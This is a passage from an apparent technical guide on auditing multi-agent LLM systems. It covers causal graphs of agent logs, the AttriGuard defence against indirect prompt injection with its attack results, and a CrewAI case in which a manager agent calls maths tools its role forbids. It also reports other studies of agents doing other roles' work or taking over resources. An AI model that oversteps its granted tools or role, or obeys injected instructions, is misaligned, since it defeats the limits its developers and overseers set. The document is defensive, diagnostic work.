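LiNGAM needs a time for every activity, but agents don't call the same tools in every run. If the manager adds the numbers itself, for example, "Calculator: addition" has no timestamp in that run. *The WHY in Business Processes* (David, Fournier and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with the same main title, solves this by splitting the log into groups of runs that contain the same set of activities, in any order. LiNGAM produces one graph per group, and a second algorithm merges the graphs.

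The merged graph has gateways, which are points where runs split or join, because simply overlaying the graphs would lose information. Suppose the calculator's division leads to "Calculator: addition" in one group and to "Manager: addition" in another. An overlaid graph would have arrows from division to both, as if every run contained two additions.

To find them, the algorithm lists the activities that each activity leads to in each group, and compares the lists. Here are three invented rows, each from a different application:

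| Activity | Leads to, in group 1 | Leads to, in group 2 | Gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner: make_plan | Researcher: search *and* Analyst: query | The same two | AND |
| Calculator: division | Calculator: addition | Manager: addition | XOR |
| Editor: review | Writer: revise *and* Writer: save | Writer: revise *and* Writer: notify | OR |

An AND gateway means that all the activities after it happen, and an XOR gateway means that exactly one of them does. The algorithm uses XOR when the lists have nothing in common. If the lists overlap only in part, as in the last row, it uses an OR gateway and stores the combinations that occurred. Without those combinations, a reader might think the writer could notify someone without revising anything.

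An "exhaustive" OR covers cases where every possible combination occurs. The paper's pseudocode for it contains an error. It discards empty lists and then checks whether the number of different lists equals 2ⁿ, where *n* is the number of following activities, but without the empty list there can be at most 2ⁿ − 1. Joins work the same way as splits, except that the algorithm compares what leads into each activity.

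Before running LiNGAM on a group, the method also rules out some arrows. The analyst sets a threshold, and LiNGAM cannot draw an arrow from *B* to *A* if *B* comes before *A* in that share of the runs or fewer. This stops a few misordered rows from reversing a dependency.

David and colleagues prove that the merged graph contains exactly the dependencies that appear in at least one group graph. The proof assumes the group graphs are correct, so if LiNGAM produces a false arrow in one group, the merged graph will include it. Their evaluation on five business logs measured computing time rather than accuracy. The largest log, with 150,370 cases, took 22 seconds.

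Grouping by activities instead of by exact order also keeps the number of groups manageable. A log of 13,087 loan applications contained 4,336 different sequences but only 103 different sets of activities. But if the manager adds the numbers in only one run out of a thousand, that run may be the only one with its set of activities, and one point is not enough to fit a line. The causal view is therefore least reliable for the rarest breaches, although the log still records them.

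### Do the assumptions hold for agents?

The loan example depends on two steps that run in parallel, but many agents run one step at a time. If an agent calls the email tool, waits for the result and then calls the archive tool, a slow email delays the archive, so LiNGAM would draw an arrow from Email to Archive. The arrow would be correct by LiNGAM's own definition, but the archive call may use nothing from the email call, and the agent might well have made it anyway. In an application that runs one step at a time, many of the arrows will only show that one call had to wait for another.

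**Hidden common causes.** LiNGAM assumes that the log contains every common cause of the activities in it. For example, a planner agent might write a plan that sends one agent to total an invoice and another to look up the supplier, in parallel. A long plan delays both calls. If the log contains only tool calls, the two call times are correlated but their common cause is missing, so LiNGAM may draw an arrow between the calls even though neither affects the other. A busy model provider can have the same effect because it slows every agent at once.

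Developers can fix part of this by logging the planning step as a separate event. The event's timestamp lets LiNGAM account for how long the plan took, but not for what it contained. If the plan included instructions for both agents to use their tools, those instructions caused both calls, but the timestamp doesn't record them.

The prompt raises a similar problem. If it varies between runs, a long document in it can slow several calls at once, just as a long plan does. A prompt that is the same in every run, as in the calculator experiment, can't produce a correlation between times, so the causal view would not show it, even though it may be the main reason that an agent multiplies before it adds.

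**Loops.** LiNGAM can't represent a cycle, but agents often repeat steps. They retry a failed call, search again with other words, or add three pairs of numbers in a row. The usual workaround is to unroll the loop and rename the calls "addition 1", "addition 2" and so on. Runs with two additions then contain different activities from runs with three, so they fall into different groups, and each group has fewer runs. For an agent that retries often, the frequency graph may be more useful than the LiNGAM graph, since the heuristics miner has formulas for short loops.

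LiNGAM's assumptions of linear relations and non-Gaussian noise are easier to defend. The time of a call is roughly the time of the previous call plus the time the model and the tool took, which is a linear relation, and delays with occasional long waits are unlikely to be Gaussian. Retries and timeouts can still add sudden jumps. LiNGAM also treats time as continuous, so timestamps in whole seconds, like those in the invented log, would be too coarse for tools that finish in milliseconds.

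Grouping runs by what happened in them can make unrelated events look related within a group, an effect known as Berkson's paradox. David and colleagues warn that splitting a log more finely than necessary can create such false dependencies. The risk may be larger with agents than with loan applications, because the model's random choices partly determine which tools appear in a run.

Fournier and colleagues do not report checking the arrows in their agent graph against a known answer, and they say the approach needs validation on real applications. A developer could test the arrows fairly easily by scripting agents with known dependencies, logging a few hundred runs and counting how many arrows LiNGAM gets right.

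### What an auditor can still conclude

None of these problems affects the nodes, which come directly from the log. The weak part is the explanation of why a call happened. For the manager and the calculator, the conclusions rank roughly like this:

| Conclusion | What it rests on | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The manager called `addition` | A row in the log | Strong, if the log names the right caller |
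| After division, either the manager or the calculator adds | Comparing runs | Strong for the runs observed |
| The addition waited for the division | Timestamps and LiNGAM's assumptions | Moderate |
| The addition used the result of the division | Nothing in the timestamps | Weak |
| The division made the manager add the numbers itself | Nothing in the timestamps | Very weak |

An auditor can therefore report the breach with confidence even if every arrow in the causal view is wrong. The arrows only suggest where to look for the reason for the breach.

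*GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) proposes labelling each dependency by the kind of evidence for it. A dependency is "observed" if the trace shows the access, for example when one step writes a file and a later step reads it. It is "declared" if the developer added logging to record it, and "inferred" if it rests on an assumption. LiNGAM's arrows would all be inferred. In the invented log, by contrast, the calculator's addition returns 3 and the next delegation asks for "multiply 3 by 4". Matching a result to a later argument is better evidence of a dependency than any timestamp, although the 3 could have come from somewhere else. Zhao notes that even an observed edge shows only shared access, not that the later step relied on what it read.

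Zhao also tested whether such graphs help predict which runs fail, using six collections of agent runs. As a control, he rewired each step's dependencies to other earlier steps, keeping the number per step the same. The real graphs predicted failure no better than the rewired ones, with an average difference of −0.0003 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test was narrow, because two of the four features he used can't change under this rewiring, so it doesn't show that the dependencies were wrong. But it is a good reason not to trust a graph merely because it looks plausible and correlates with the outcomes.

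Some links don't have to be inferred. *AgentLoupe* (2026) describes a monitor in the operating system's kernel that gives each exchange with the model an identifier. Every action that follows from the exchange carries this identifier, even if the action passes through other processes, files or network connections. An auditor can then look up which model response led to which action, but not why the model gave that response.

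### Changing the input and running the step again

The most direct way to find out whether something caused a tool call is to change it and see whether the agent still makes the call. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to stop indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Once those instructions can no longer influence the agent, it should still make the calls that follow from the user's request but not the ones the hidden text caused.

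AttriGuard checks each tool call before it runs:

1. The agent proposes a call in the normal way, having read the original material.
2. A second model rewrites the outside material to keep the facts but weaken anything that might steer the agent. It turns code-like structures into ordinary sentences and changes "You should send the report" to "The text states that the report should be sent." A stricter setting also tones down reasons, such as a claim that a payment is required.
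3. The agent faces the same step again with the rewritten material. Its earlier actions stay exactly as they were, so the two versions can't drift apart over several steps.
4. AttriGuard compares the calls. If the second attempt contains no call to the same tool, it blocks the original. If the tool and the arguments match, the call runs. If only the arguments differ, another model judges whether the original call still fits the user's task.

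The repeated step only produces a proposal and never runs a tool, so the check can't send a second email or make a second payment.

He and colleagues tested AttriGuard with four models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, chat and banking tasks, using 882 combinations of a task and an attack. None of the four standard attacks succeeded against AttriGuard. Without a defence, they succeeded on average 16.9 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15.5 percent on Llama 3.3 70B. With AttriGuard, the share of ordinary tasks completed rose from 57.6 to 67.4 percent on Gemini and fell from 59.8 to 54.4 percent on Llama. CaMeL, a stricter defence that plans before it reads any outside material, also stopped every attack, but Gemini completed only 38 percent of the tasks with it.

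The researchers then let an attacker who knew the defence try up to 200 versions of each attack on a sample of 61 cases. AttriGuard's failure rate rose to 6.6 percent on Gemini (four cases) and 9.8 percent on Llama (six cases). The best of the other defences tested had failure rates of 29.5 and 24.6 percent. Allowing 500 attempts per case on Gemini did not change AttriGuard's rate. In every successful attack, the hidden text pointed the agent to a website that supposedly had more information. Visiting it was a plausible part of the user's task, so the agent still made the call after the rewriting.

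With AttriGuard, an average task took 32 seconds instead of 11 on Gemini, and 41 instead of 14 on Llama. False alarms are also more likely in long tasks, because every legitimate call has to pass its own check. On the travel tasks, some of which need up to 18 calls, Llama completed about 20 percent fewer with AttriGuard. All four models are well behind current ones, so the exact rates may not hold today.

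In other experiments in the paper, the mildest rewriting, which only flattens code-like structures, let 12.2 percent of the strongest standard attacks on GPT-4.1-mini succeed. Requiring identical arguments stopped all of these attacks but reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 70.6 to 64.7 percent, because a model often words the same call slightly differently.

### Applying this to a breach of responsibility

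AttriGuard would not catch the manager in the calculator application. No outside text told the manager to add the numbers, so it would probably propose the same addition the second time, and the call would go through. AttriGuard checks where a call came from, not whether the tool belongs to the agent's role. It could still help an auditor who has already found a breach determine whether an attack caused it or the agent went beyond its role unprompted.

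A developer can use the same technique to test other suspected causes. Suppose that, in the log, the manager often adds the numbers itself right after a failed delegation. The developer saves the state of the run just before the addition and makes a copy in which the delegation tool returned a normal answer that the calculator is ready. The developer then has the manager take its next step 50 times from each version, with the tools switched off. If it requests `addition` 45 times after the error and 5 times without it (invented numbers), the error is very probably a cause. The log alone could hardly establish this, because runs with errors might differ from the others in many ways.

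Replaying each version once would not be enough, because the model's output might differ between runs even at a temperature of zero. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore samples a step repeatedly from the same model and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts. Its validation used artificial cases in which the true cause was known.

Most tools of this kind look for the cause of a wrong answer. *CausalFlow* (2026), for example, replaces one step of a failed run, reruns all the later steps, and identifies the step as a cause if at least one replacement makes the run succeed. Because the later steps are also random, a rerun may occasionally succeed for reasons unrelated to the replacement. Such a tool also can't explain why a manager did the addition itself if the answer was correct, because the run didn't fail. To study a breach, the developer has to change the tool's measured outcome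 from "the answer was wrong" to "the manager called `addition`".

Replaying whole runs also takes more compute than replaying one step, and it requires simulated tools wherever a real call would spend money or send a message. The developer can reduce this work by replaying only from the few points where the two graphs show runs splitting between an agent that should make a call and one that should not.

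## A worked case: the manager that did the calculator's work

Fournier and colleagues found a split of this kind in their calculator application. After the calculator agent did the division, either it or the manager did the addition. The experiment is small, but it covers the whole process from a log to a repaired specification, and two of its steps went wrong in instructive ways.

### The application and its instructions

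The application has three CrewAI agents, all running Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta.

| Agent | Job, according to its role text | Declared tools | May delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expression Decomposer | Break the formula into steps, never calculate | None | No |
| Calculator | Calculate, using only the tools | Five maths tools | No |
| Project Manager | Coordinate and delegate, never call tools | None | Yes |

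The maths tools are `addition`, `subtraction`, `multiplication`, `division` and `evaluate_parentheses`. The manager's goal includes the words "you are not allowed to call tools only to delegate work to other agents", and its backstory repeats the ban. Read literally, the ban would also forbid delegation, because a CrewAI manager delegates by calling a tool, but the intended meaning is clear enough. The specification grants the five maths tools only to the calculator, so the manager commits a breach if it calls any of them.

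Other parts of the specification conflict with the ban on the manager using the maths tools. The code attaches these tools to the whole crew, not just to the calculator. The calculation task lists all five tools and includes the instruction "You MUST use the exact tool matching the operation". In CrewAI's hierarchical process, the manager starts on each task before any worker does, so it probably read this instruction alongside the ban.

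The researchers ran the application 290 times on the same formula, 1 + 2 − 3 * 4/5, which contains each arithmetic operation once. The task text also fixes the order: "First do Multiplication then Division then Addition and lastly Subtraction". A run that followed the specification would therefore contain these four calls, all by the calculator:

| Step | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `multiplication(3, 4)` | 12 |
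| 2 | `division(12, 5)` | 2.4 |
| 3 | `addition(1, 2)` | 3 |
| 4 | `subtraction(3, 2.4)` | 0.6 |

### What the 290 runs showed

The manager called maths tools itself in the majority of the 290 runs. Fournier and colleagues give no exact count, so we know only that at least 146 runs contained a breach. They also don't report how many of the answers were correct.

The calculator did the division in at least 122 runs, and in a hierarchical crew it only gets work when the manager delegates, so a broken delegation tool can't be the whole explanation. Delegation may still have failed in other runs.

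The frequency graph showed a second oddity. The calculator sometimes called `evaluate_parentheses`, although the formula has no parentheses. The researchers read the logs and found that the model had put parentheses around parts of the formula for no apparent reason. This isn't a breach, because the tool belongs to the calculator, so comparing observed pairs with granted pairs would never flag it. Spotting the problem required knowing that the original formula had no parentheses. The call did no obvious harm here, but an unnecessary call to a paid service or a payment tool could be harmful.

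### The split after division

The researchers followed one of several gateways in the causal graph, which they labelled XOR_0. They restated it as a sentence to make it easier to check: after the calculator calls `division`, either the calculator or the manager calls `addition`.

They then had to decide whether this split was a decision point or a variation point. A decision point is a split that the specification requires, for example through an instruction to send large invoices to a second agent. A variation point arises only because the model behaves differently from run to run, so a developer may want to remove it.

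At least 146 runs contained a breach, but only 122 runs passed through the XOR_0 gateway, so at least 24 breaching runs never reached it. The manager may have done the division in some of those runs too. Fournier and colleagues say that in a realistic project the developer would probably examine every gateway.

### Asking a language model to find the rule

Static analysis means examining a program without running it. Much of an agent's specification is ordinary prose, which conventional static analysis tools can't interpret, so the researchers used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B. They gave it the specification and the sentence about XOR_0, and asked it to highlight a statement that was equivalent to the rule, followed from the rule, or implied the rule.

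The model picked the order of operations from the calculation task and answered that this statement implied the rule. It reasoned that addition comes after division and that either agent could do the addition, though it noted that the statement doesn't mention the agents. Because of this match, XOR_0 counted as a decision point, meaning intended behaviour.

That answer is wrong, as becomes clear once the rule is split into its parts:

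| Part of the rule | What the specification contains |
|---|---|
| Addition comes after division | The order of operations, which supports it |
| The calculator may add | The calculator's goal, which supports it |
| The manager may add | The manager's goal and backstory, which forbid it |

The order of operations also can't explain why runs go two different ways, because it puts addition after division in every run. Fournier and colleagues noticed that the match did not account for the switch between agents and said the developer should look into it. But a developer who trusted the automated answer would have classified the breach as intended behaviour.

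The wording of the request probably contributed. All three options are for a statement that agrees with the rule in some way. There was no option for a statement that contradicts the rule or for finding nothing. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), a study of failures in agent traces, uses a stricter prompt. The prompt instructs a model to extract forbidden sequences of tools from a system prompt, using only explicit prohibitions, and to return an empty list if there are none. A program then checks each consecutive pair of calls against the list.

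A developer could adapt this to roles by asking for forbidden pairs of agent and tool. For the calculator application, the correct output would include the manager paired with each of the five maths tools. The developer could also break each rule into its parts, as in the table, and ask whether the specification supports, contradicts or doesn't mention each part.

Requiring a verbatim quotation also helps, because ordinary code can check that the quotation appears in the text. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this check in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* when they had a model extract approval rules from company policies. The check catches invented quotations but not bad inferences. Llama quoted the calculator specification accurately but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

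Llama 3.3 70B was also the model running the agents. If it tends to overlook the manager's ban while working, it may well overlook the ban while reading the specification. A different model would be a more independent check, as would a person, who could read a specification this short in a few minutes.

### How many runs are enough

Fournier and colleagues also calculated whether 122 runs were enough to judge the split. Let *p* be the share of runs that take one of the branches. To estimate *p* within a margin of error *E*, the required number of runs is:

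*n* = *Z*² · *p*(1 − *p*) / *E*²

*Z* is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. The researchers report that their 122 runs gave a margin of error of 5.66 percentage points, and that 157 runs would reduce it to 5.

They don't report *p* itself, but it can be inferred from these figures. If 14 runs took one branch and 108 the other, the formula gives:

*n* = 1.96² × (14/122) × (108/122) / 0.05² ≈ 156.1

This rounds up to 157 runs. The same split, 14 to 108, also gives a margin of 5.66 points for 122 runs. No other split fits, since 13 to 109 would require 147 runs and 15 to 107 would require 166. The figures don't show whether the manager did the addition after the calculator's division in 14 of these runs (about 11 percent) or 108 (about 89 percent), because *p*(1 − *p*) is the same either way.

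A second calculation gives the chance of missing a branch entirely. If the branch occurs in a share *p* of runs, that chance is (1 − *p*)ⁿ after *n* runs. For a branch that occurs 1 percent of the time, it falls to about 5 percent at 298 runs. Only the 122 of 290 runs that reached the gateway count toward this total, which leaves a shortfall of 176. Getting 176 more through the gateway would take about 176 × 290/122 ≈ 418 further runs of the whole application.

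| Aim | Runs through XOR_0 | Runs of the whole application |
|---|---|---|
| What the researchers had | 122 | 290 |
| Estimate the split within 5 points | 157 | About 373 |
| See a 1 percent branch at least once | 298 | About 708 |

They stopped at 290 because they considered a margin of 5.66 points satisfactory for such a simple application. That is reasonable for estimating the split, but stopping there left a 29 percent chance (0.99¹²²) of missing a third branch that occurs in 1 percent of the runs through the gateway.

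For an auditor, the second calculation is usually more useful. A margin of 5 points is too wide to reveal much about a breach that happens once in a hundred runs, which may be far too often for a payment tool. The same formula also gives an upper limit on the breach rate when a test finds no breaches. Suppose a developer repairs the application, runs it 290 times and finds no breach. Solving (1 − *p*)²⁹⁰ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.0103, so the developer can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 1 percent. A manager that breaches its role once in a thousand runs would still pass this test about 75 percent of the time.

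All of this assumes that the runs are independent and that nothing changes between them. After a new model version or an edited prompt, the count restarts from zero.

### The two repairs

Fournier and colleagues first added `tools=[]` to the manager's definition to explicitly forbid it from using tools. They write that this "eliminated the manager agent's breach of responsibility", but in the same sentence they say that the manager still invoked some tools. By their own definition, these calls were still breaches. Perhaps they meant that the configuration now matched the role.

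The causal graph the researchers drew after this change suggests that the breach was still extensive. It has two agents and nine tool nodes. Each of the four arithmetic tools appears twice, so both agents still called all four. The researchers don't report how often the manager called them, and the rate may have fallen.

The change was smaller than it looks, because the manager's declared tool list was already empty by default. If its calls ran, its effective list must still have included the maths tools. If the log also counted failed requests, the problem would be less serious, but the researchers don't mention any errors.

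The second repair kept `tools=[]` and rewrote two pieces of text. The calculation task now began, "ONLY the Calculator should use tools for this task", and told the manager to delegate all of it. The manager's new backstory said that it never calculates, has no access to tools and must not try to use them. After this, only the calculator called maths tools. The new graph has four tool nodes, one for each operation, and no XOR gateways. The unnecessary call to `evaluate_parentheses` is also gone, although neither edit mentioned it.

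| Version | Manager's `tools` field | Ban on tool use by the manager | Agents calling maths tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Not set | In its goal and backstory | Calculator and manager |
| First repair | `[]` | Unchanged | Calculator and manager |
| Second repair | `[]` | Stricter backstory, and also in the task | Calculator only |

The new task text may account for most of the improvement, because it removed the conflict between an order to use the tools and a ban on using them. But the researchers changed the task and the backstory together, so they would need to test each edit separately to know which one mattered. They also don't report how many times they ran the repaired versions. Zero breaches would put the breach rate below about 1 percent if they did 290 runs, but only below about 10 percent if they did 30.

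Results from other applications give some reason for caution about text-only repairs. *Mind Your Own Role* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied two systems in which agents play the staff of a software company. It counted a task as overstepped if any agent did another role's work, such as a code reviewer rewriting the code. In ChatDev, running Qwen2.5-7B, this happened in 42.67 percent of tasks. Adding examples of good and bad behaviour to the role prompts reduced it to 25.92 percent. In MetaGPT, running Llama 3.1 8B, the same change reduced it from 25.33 to 18.75 percent.

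These models are much smaller than Llama 3.3 70B, and a language model, GPT-4o, judged what counted as overstepping. Much of the overstepping was written text rather than tool calls. Still, better wording helped noticeably, though it did not solve the problem.

Yang and colleagues reduced overstepping further by changing the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while writing). For each role, they measured how the activations shift when the role text is present. They then added this shift to the activations while the agent was writing, more strongly whenever a small classifier predicted that the agent was about to overstep. Overstepping fell to about 8 percent of tasks in both systems. The method requires access to the model's internals, so a developer who uses a closed model through a web service can't apply it.

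Stopping the manager from calculating can also make the answers worse, because the result then depends on what the manager tells the calculator. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent that searches the web with a manager-like agent that has to delegate every search. They asked four models for simple facts, such as the year a book came out. On facts too recent for the models to know, the single agents got 75 percent right and the delegating agents 66 percent. In one case, the delegating agent needed the release year of a 2026 novel, *The Night We Met*, but asked its helper about a song with the same title. The helper gave the song's release year, 2015, instead of the novel's.

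In another condition, delegation was optional, so the delegating agents committed no breach when they answered 21 percent of the items from memory. But the repaired manager could similarly add 1 and 2 without a tool. A developer should therefore check that every repaired run contains all four calculator calls, that the manager made none of them, and that the run ends in 0.6.

### What the graph added

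The breach was visible in the log without a graph. Both repairs also follow from comparing the log with the specification, since neither relies on the fact that the split comes after division.

The causal graph did show where one of the switches happened. The manager took over just after the calculator had divided successfully, partway through work it had already delegated. This gives the developer a specific step to replay. But with only five tools in the application, counting which agent did the addition after the calculator divided would have shown the same thing. The graph would probably be more useful with dozens of tools, when nobody knows in advance which steps to count.

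An auditor who examines only gateways can also miss a breach that the list of pairs would show. If the manager had done the addition in all 290 runs, the breach would have been as bad as possible, but there would have been no split and therefore no XOR_0.

Members of the same IBM group ran into this problem in later work. In *Semantic Feature Analysis*, David, Mulian and colleagues (2026) compare repeated runs to find what a prompt left unclear, then automatically add corrective sentences to the prompt. They note that such comparisons miss defects present in every run, and they added a separate check for those.

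Their method could in principle have produced the calculator's second repair. The version meant for a single repeated task groups an agent's outputs by behaviour, and a person or a model chooses the desirable group once. The method then looks for the features that distinguish this group and turns them into instructions. The published experiments tested only a different version, which learns from runs that a benchmark has marked as passed or failed. That version raised accuracy on GAIA, a set of research questions, by 5.2 percentage points. Neither version has been tested to see whether it reduces breaches of responsibility.

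### Would a newer model do the same?

The experiment used one formula, one model and one toy application. The choice of formula matters because the specification's order of operations works for this formula but is wrong in general. It puts all multiplication before any division, which turns 8 / 4 * 2 into 1 instead of 4. With another formula, the agents might disagree with their instructions or use `evaluate_parentheses` for good reason, and the breach rate could rise or fall. Fournier and colleagues call for tests with several inputs, on real applications and in other frameworks.

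The model is also old. Meta released Llama 3.3 in December 2024, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the calculator experiment with a newer model. Related experiments have had mixed results.

Newer models seem much better at obeying an explicit ban. In *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) gave two versions of GPT-5.6 a set of 14 office tasks. In each task, the agent could reach its target only by using a tool that its instructions prohibited. In one, an invoice had no contract and had to be suspended, but the agent had a tool called `force_code` that would complete it anyway. The agents never used the forbidden tool in 840 runs. By the same formula as above, zero uses in a single group of 84 runs puts the true rate for that group below 3.5 percent.

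*Permitted but Unauthorized* reports a similar change between generations. Older Claude models took over another agent's resources in nine out of ten episodes of one test, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 did so in none of 100.

Roles in a team seem to be harder to keep apart. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) divided programming and data tasks between a planner, an executor that edits the files and a verifier that approves or rejects the result. In one condition, only the prompts separated the roles, while in the other, each agent ran in its own container with only the files and tools for its role. The experiment covered 25 tasks and models from three companies.

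The verifier tried to edit the executor's code 256 times in 150 runs with prompts alone, and 72 times in 148 runs with separate containers. The share of tasks solved didn't differ significantly. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because agents in the prompt-only condition also shared their message history. As a side effect of separation, cases in which the executor did its own planning rose from 261 to 416.

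Taking tools away doesn't guarantee that agents will delegate, either. Yu and colleagues built a simulated company with 11 agents, where each agent sees only its own tools and the servers reject calls from any other agent. They tested 12 models, most of them from 2026. The agents often failed to delegate when the task required it, or delegated without passing on enough information. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, completed 62 percent of the tasks.

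These results may differ because some instructions were clearer than others. Xu and Wu's agents worked alone, under a rule that named the forbidden tool. The calculator's manager had a general ban in its own text, but its task included an order to use the tools. A current frontier model would probably breach its role less often than Llama did, but with such contradictory instructions a rate of zero is far from certain. This would be easy to test, since the IBM paper prints all of the specification except the decomposition task and the tools' code.

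## Declaring tool lists that hold

Better wording lowers the breach rate, but a tool that the manager can't call rules the breach out. Let *E* be the set of (agent, tool) pairs on the effective tool lists. Every call that runs uses a tool on the caller's effective list, so the observed pairs *O* all lie inside *E*. With *G* again standing for the pairs that the specification grants, it follows that:

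*B* = *O* \ *G* ⊆ *E* \ *G*

If *E* \ *G* is empty, no run can contain a breach of responsibility. Test runs give a much weaker assurance, since 290 clean runs only put the breach rate below about 1 percent. But the guarantee holds only if *E* is correct, and the framework produces the effective lists in *E* by applying its own rules to the lists the developer declares.

### How CrewAI combines the lists

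The descriptions in CrewAI's code suggest that a task's tool list should narrow the agent's. But as an answer in *Tool Best Practice* points out, nothing enforces this, and the task's tools replace the agent's entirely.

CrewAI's tests confirm that a task's tools replace the agent's tools in the sequential process, where agents work through the tasks in a fixed order. One test gives an agent a tool called "Test Tool" and gives its task "Another Test Tool". It then intercepts the step that starts the task and checks that the tools passed along include "Another Test Tool" but not "Test Tool". The list also contains a delegation tool because the agent in this test is allowed to delegate.

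For one agent working on one task, the rule is roughly:

*E*(agent, task) = *T* ∪ *D* ∪ *X*

*T* is the task's list if it contains anything, and otherwise the agent's list. *D* holds the two delegation tools if the agent may delegate, and *X* holds whatever other settings add. Here is how this works out for a few combinations:

| Agent's list | Task's list | May delegate | Effective list |
|---|---|---|---|
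| `addition` | Omitted | No | `addition` |
| `addition` | `[]` | No | `addition` |
| `addition` | `division` | No | `division` |
| `[]` | `division` | No | `division` |
| `addition` | `division` | Yes | `division` and the two delegation tools |

The dangerous rows are the second and fourth. An empty list on a task means "use the agent's tools", so a developer can't write `tools=[]` on a task to stop the calculator from calculating while it summarises its results. The developer could use a second agent with no tools instead. An empty list on an agent means only that the agent has no tools of its own, and any task can still supply some.

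*D* depends on the rest of the crew. CrewAI adds no delegation tools to a single-agent crew, so adding a second agent can lengthen the first one's effective list without any change to its definition. CrewAI's training mode, in which a person gives the agents feedback, turns off delegation for every agent. A list printed during training is therefore shorter than the one in production.

*X* is harder to keep track of. In another of CrewAI's tests, a programmer agent asked to add 2 and 2 declares no tools but has `allow_code_execution=True`, so its effective list contains one tool, a code interpreter. The same flag would let a manager do any sum in Python without calling `addition`.

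An application can also get tools from separate servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. With CrewAI's MCP adapter, the agent's tool list matches the server's. The developer writes `tools=tools` without naming any tools, so a server update can change what the agent can do. A third-party guide, *Tools, @tool decorator, and MCP*, describes filters that allow or deny individual tools from each server, and a way to attach only one tool. An allow filter is safer because a deny filter lets through every tool the server adds later.

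Hosting services can add more tools to an agent's list. According to DataRobot's *Tools and MCP (CrewAI sample)*, the company's wrapper keeps each agent's own tools and appends any that it injects at run time. So an application that passes an audit on a developer's laptop can have longer tool lists once deployed.

### Why `tools=[]` may not have stopped the manager

In a hierarchical crew, CrewAI requires the manager's tool list to be empty. If the list contains a tool, CrewAI stops the run with the error "Manager agent should not have tools". It also changes a manager's `allow_delegation` setting from false to true. In the forum thread *CrewAI Hierarchical Process*, a developer using version 0.201.1 reported that a crew failed when its travel-planning manager had a tool for marking steps as done. The internal error read only "orange". The crew ran normally without the tool, or with the tool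 in a sequential process.

This rule therefore allowed only the `tools=[]` that Fournier and colleagues at IBM added to their manager. They don't explain why the manager could still call maths tools, so what follows is an inference.

The calculation task in their application lists all five maths tools. In a hierarchical crew, the manager starts each task. If the rule for sequential crews also applies here, the task's list would replace the manager's empty one, and the manager would have the five maths tools plus the two delegation tools.

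A user's observation in *Does hierarchical process even work?* supports this, though it is only one report on one version. The user let CrewAI create the manager and found that it received a content planner's task with all the planner's tools, then tried to do the task itself. CrewAI's hierarchical tests don't settle the matter because their workers have no tools, so the manager ends up with exactly two tools whether or not CrewAI passes it a task's tools.

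Failed delegation, which users describe in *Issue* and *Hierarchical Process*, can explain why a manager would try to do the work itself, but not how it got access to `addition`. If the IBM log also counted failed requests, the manager may never have had that access. A developer with the log could check by looking for a result or an error next to each of the manager's calls.

If the inference is right, it has some awkward consequences:

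- The researchers' second repair, which rewrote the task and the backstory, probably left the maths tools within the manager's reach. The manager stopped using them, but only because of the text.
- Deleting the tools from the task may not be enough. A task with an empty list takes over the tools of the agent assigned to it, so a task assigned to the calculator would pass the calculator's tools to the manager. This would fit what the forum user saw.
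- A tool attached only to the task could end up with the wrong agent. CrewAI creates a temporary task when the manager delegates, and if that task doesn't carry the original's tools, the manager can call the tool and the calculator can't.

The cleanest arrangement would be to give the maths tools to the calculator agent, leave the task's tool list empty and assign the task to nobody, so that the manager has no list to take over. But an unassigned task gives the manager more coworkers to choose from, including wrong ones. In CrewAI's tests, the delegation tools offer only the assigned agent if the task has one, and every worker if it doesn't.

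### What an omitted list means in other frameworks

A developer who learns one framework's defaults can easily misread another's. The table compares CrewAI with four alternatives. The entries for those four describe 2025 releases, and any update can change the defaults.

| Framework | List omitted | List empty | What a child agent gets | Call to an unlisted tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | Agent: no tools of its own. Task: the agent's tools | Same as omitted | Its own tools | CrewAI records a failure and by default continues |
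| OpenAI Agents SDK | No tools | No tools | Its own tools | An error ends the run |
| LangGraph | The model sees no tools | The model sees no tools | Whatever the developer connects to it | The model gets an error message, if the tool node lacks the tool |
| Claude Code subagents | All tools of the main conversation | Unsafe to rely on | Its own list, or the parent's tools if it has none | The model gets an error message |
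| MCP | All of the server's tools, unless the client filters them | Depends on the client's filter | MCP has no notion of a child agent | The server returns an error |

Claude Code has the riskiest default for separating roles, because a subagent defined without a `tools` field gets its parent's tools. If a developer carefully describes a subagent as only a code reviewer but forgets the field, the reviewer can still edit files and run commands. Leaving the field empty is not a safe way to remove those tools, since the definition is a YAML header and YAML reads a field with nothing after the colon as a missing value. A short list of harmless tools is clearer.

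LangGraph has a different problem, because the developer binds one list of tools to the model and gives another to a tool node, the part of the program that executes calls. If the manager and the calculator share a tool node, that node includes `addition`. The tool isn't on the list bound to the manager's model, but if the model requests it anyway, the node runs it, so the manager's effective tool list is longer than the one in its prompt.

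MCP clients can have the same gap. A client may hide a tool from the model by filtering the server's list, but the server still accepts calls to the hidden tool unless the client also blocks them.

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) write in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, that in a well-formed system authority only shrinks as it passes from one agent to the next. Inheriting tools follows this principle, since the child agent never gets more than its parent had. But in the calculator application, the calculator has to hold a tool that the manager lacks. The developer can meet this need without breaking the principle by granting `addition` to the calculator directly and having the manager pass on only the user's request. This doesn't work if the framework builds the child's list from the parent's, because the manager then needs `addition`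 in order to hand it down.

### Four places to put a restriction

A developer can tell the manager not to calculate, hide `addition` from its model, have the program refuse the call, or withhold the credentials a tool needs. These restrictions stop different things and have different drawbacks.

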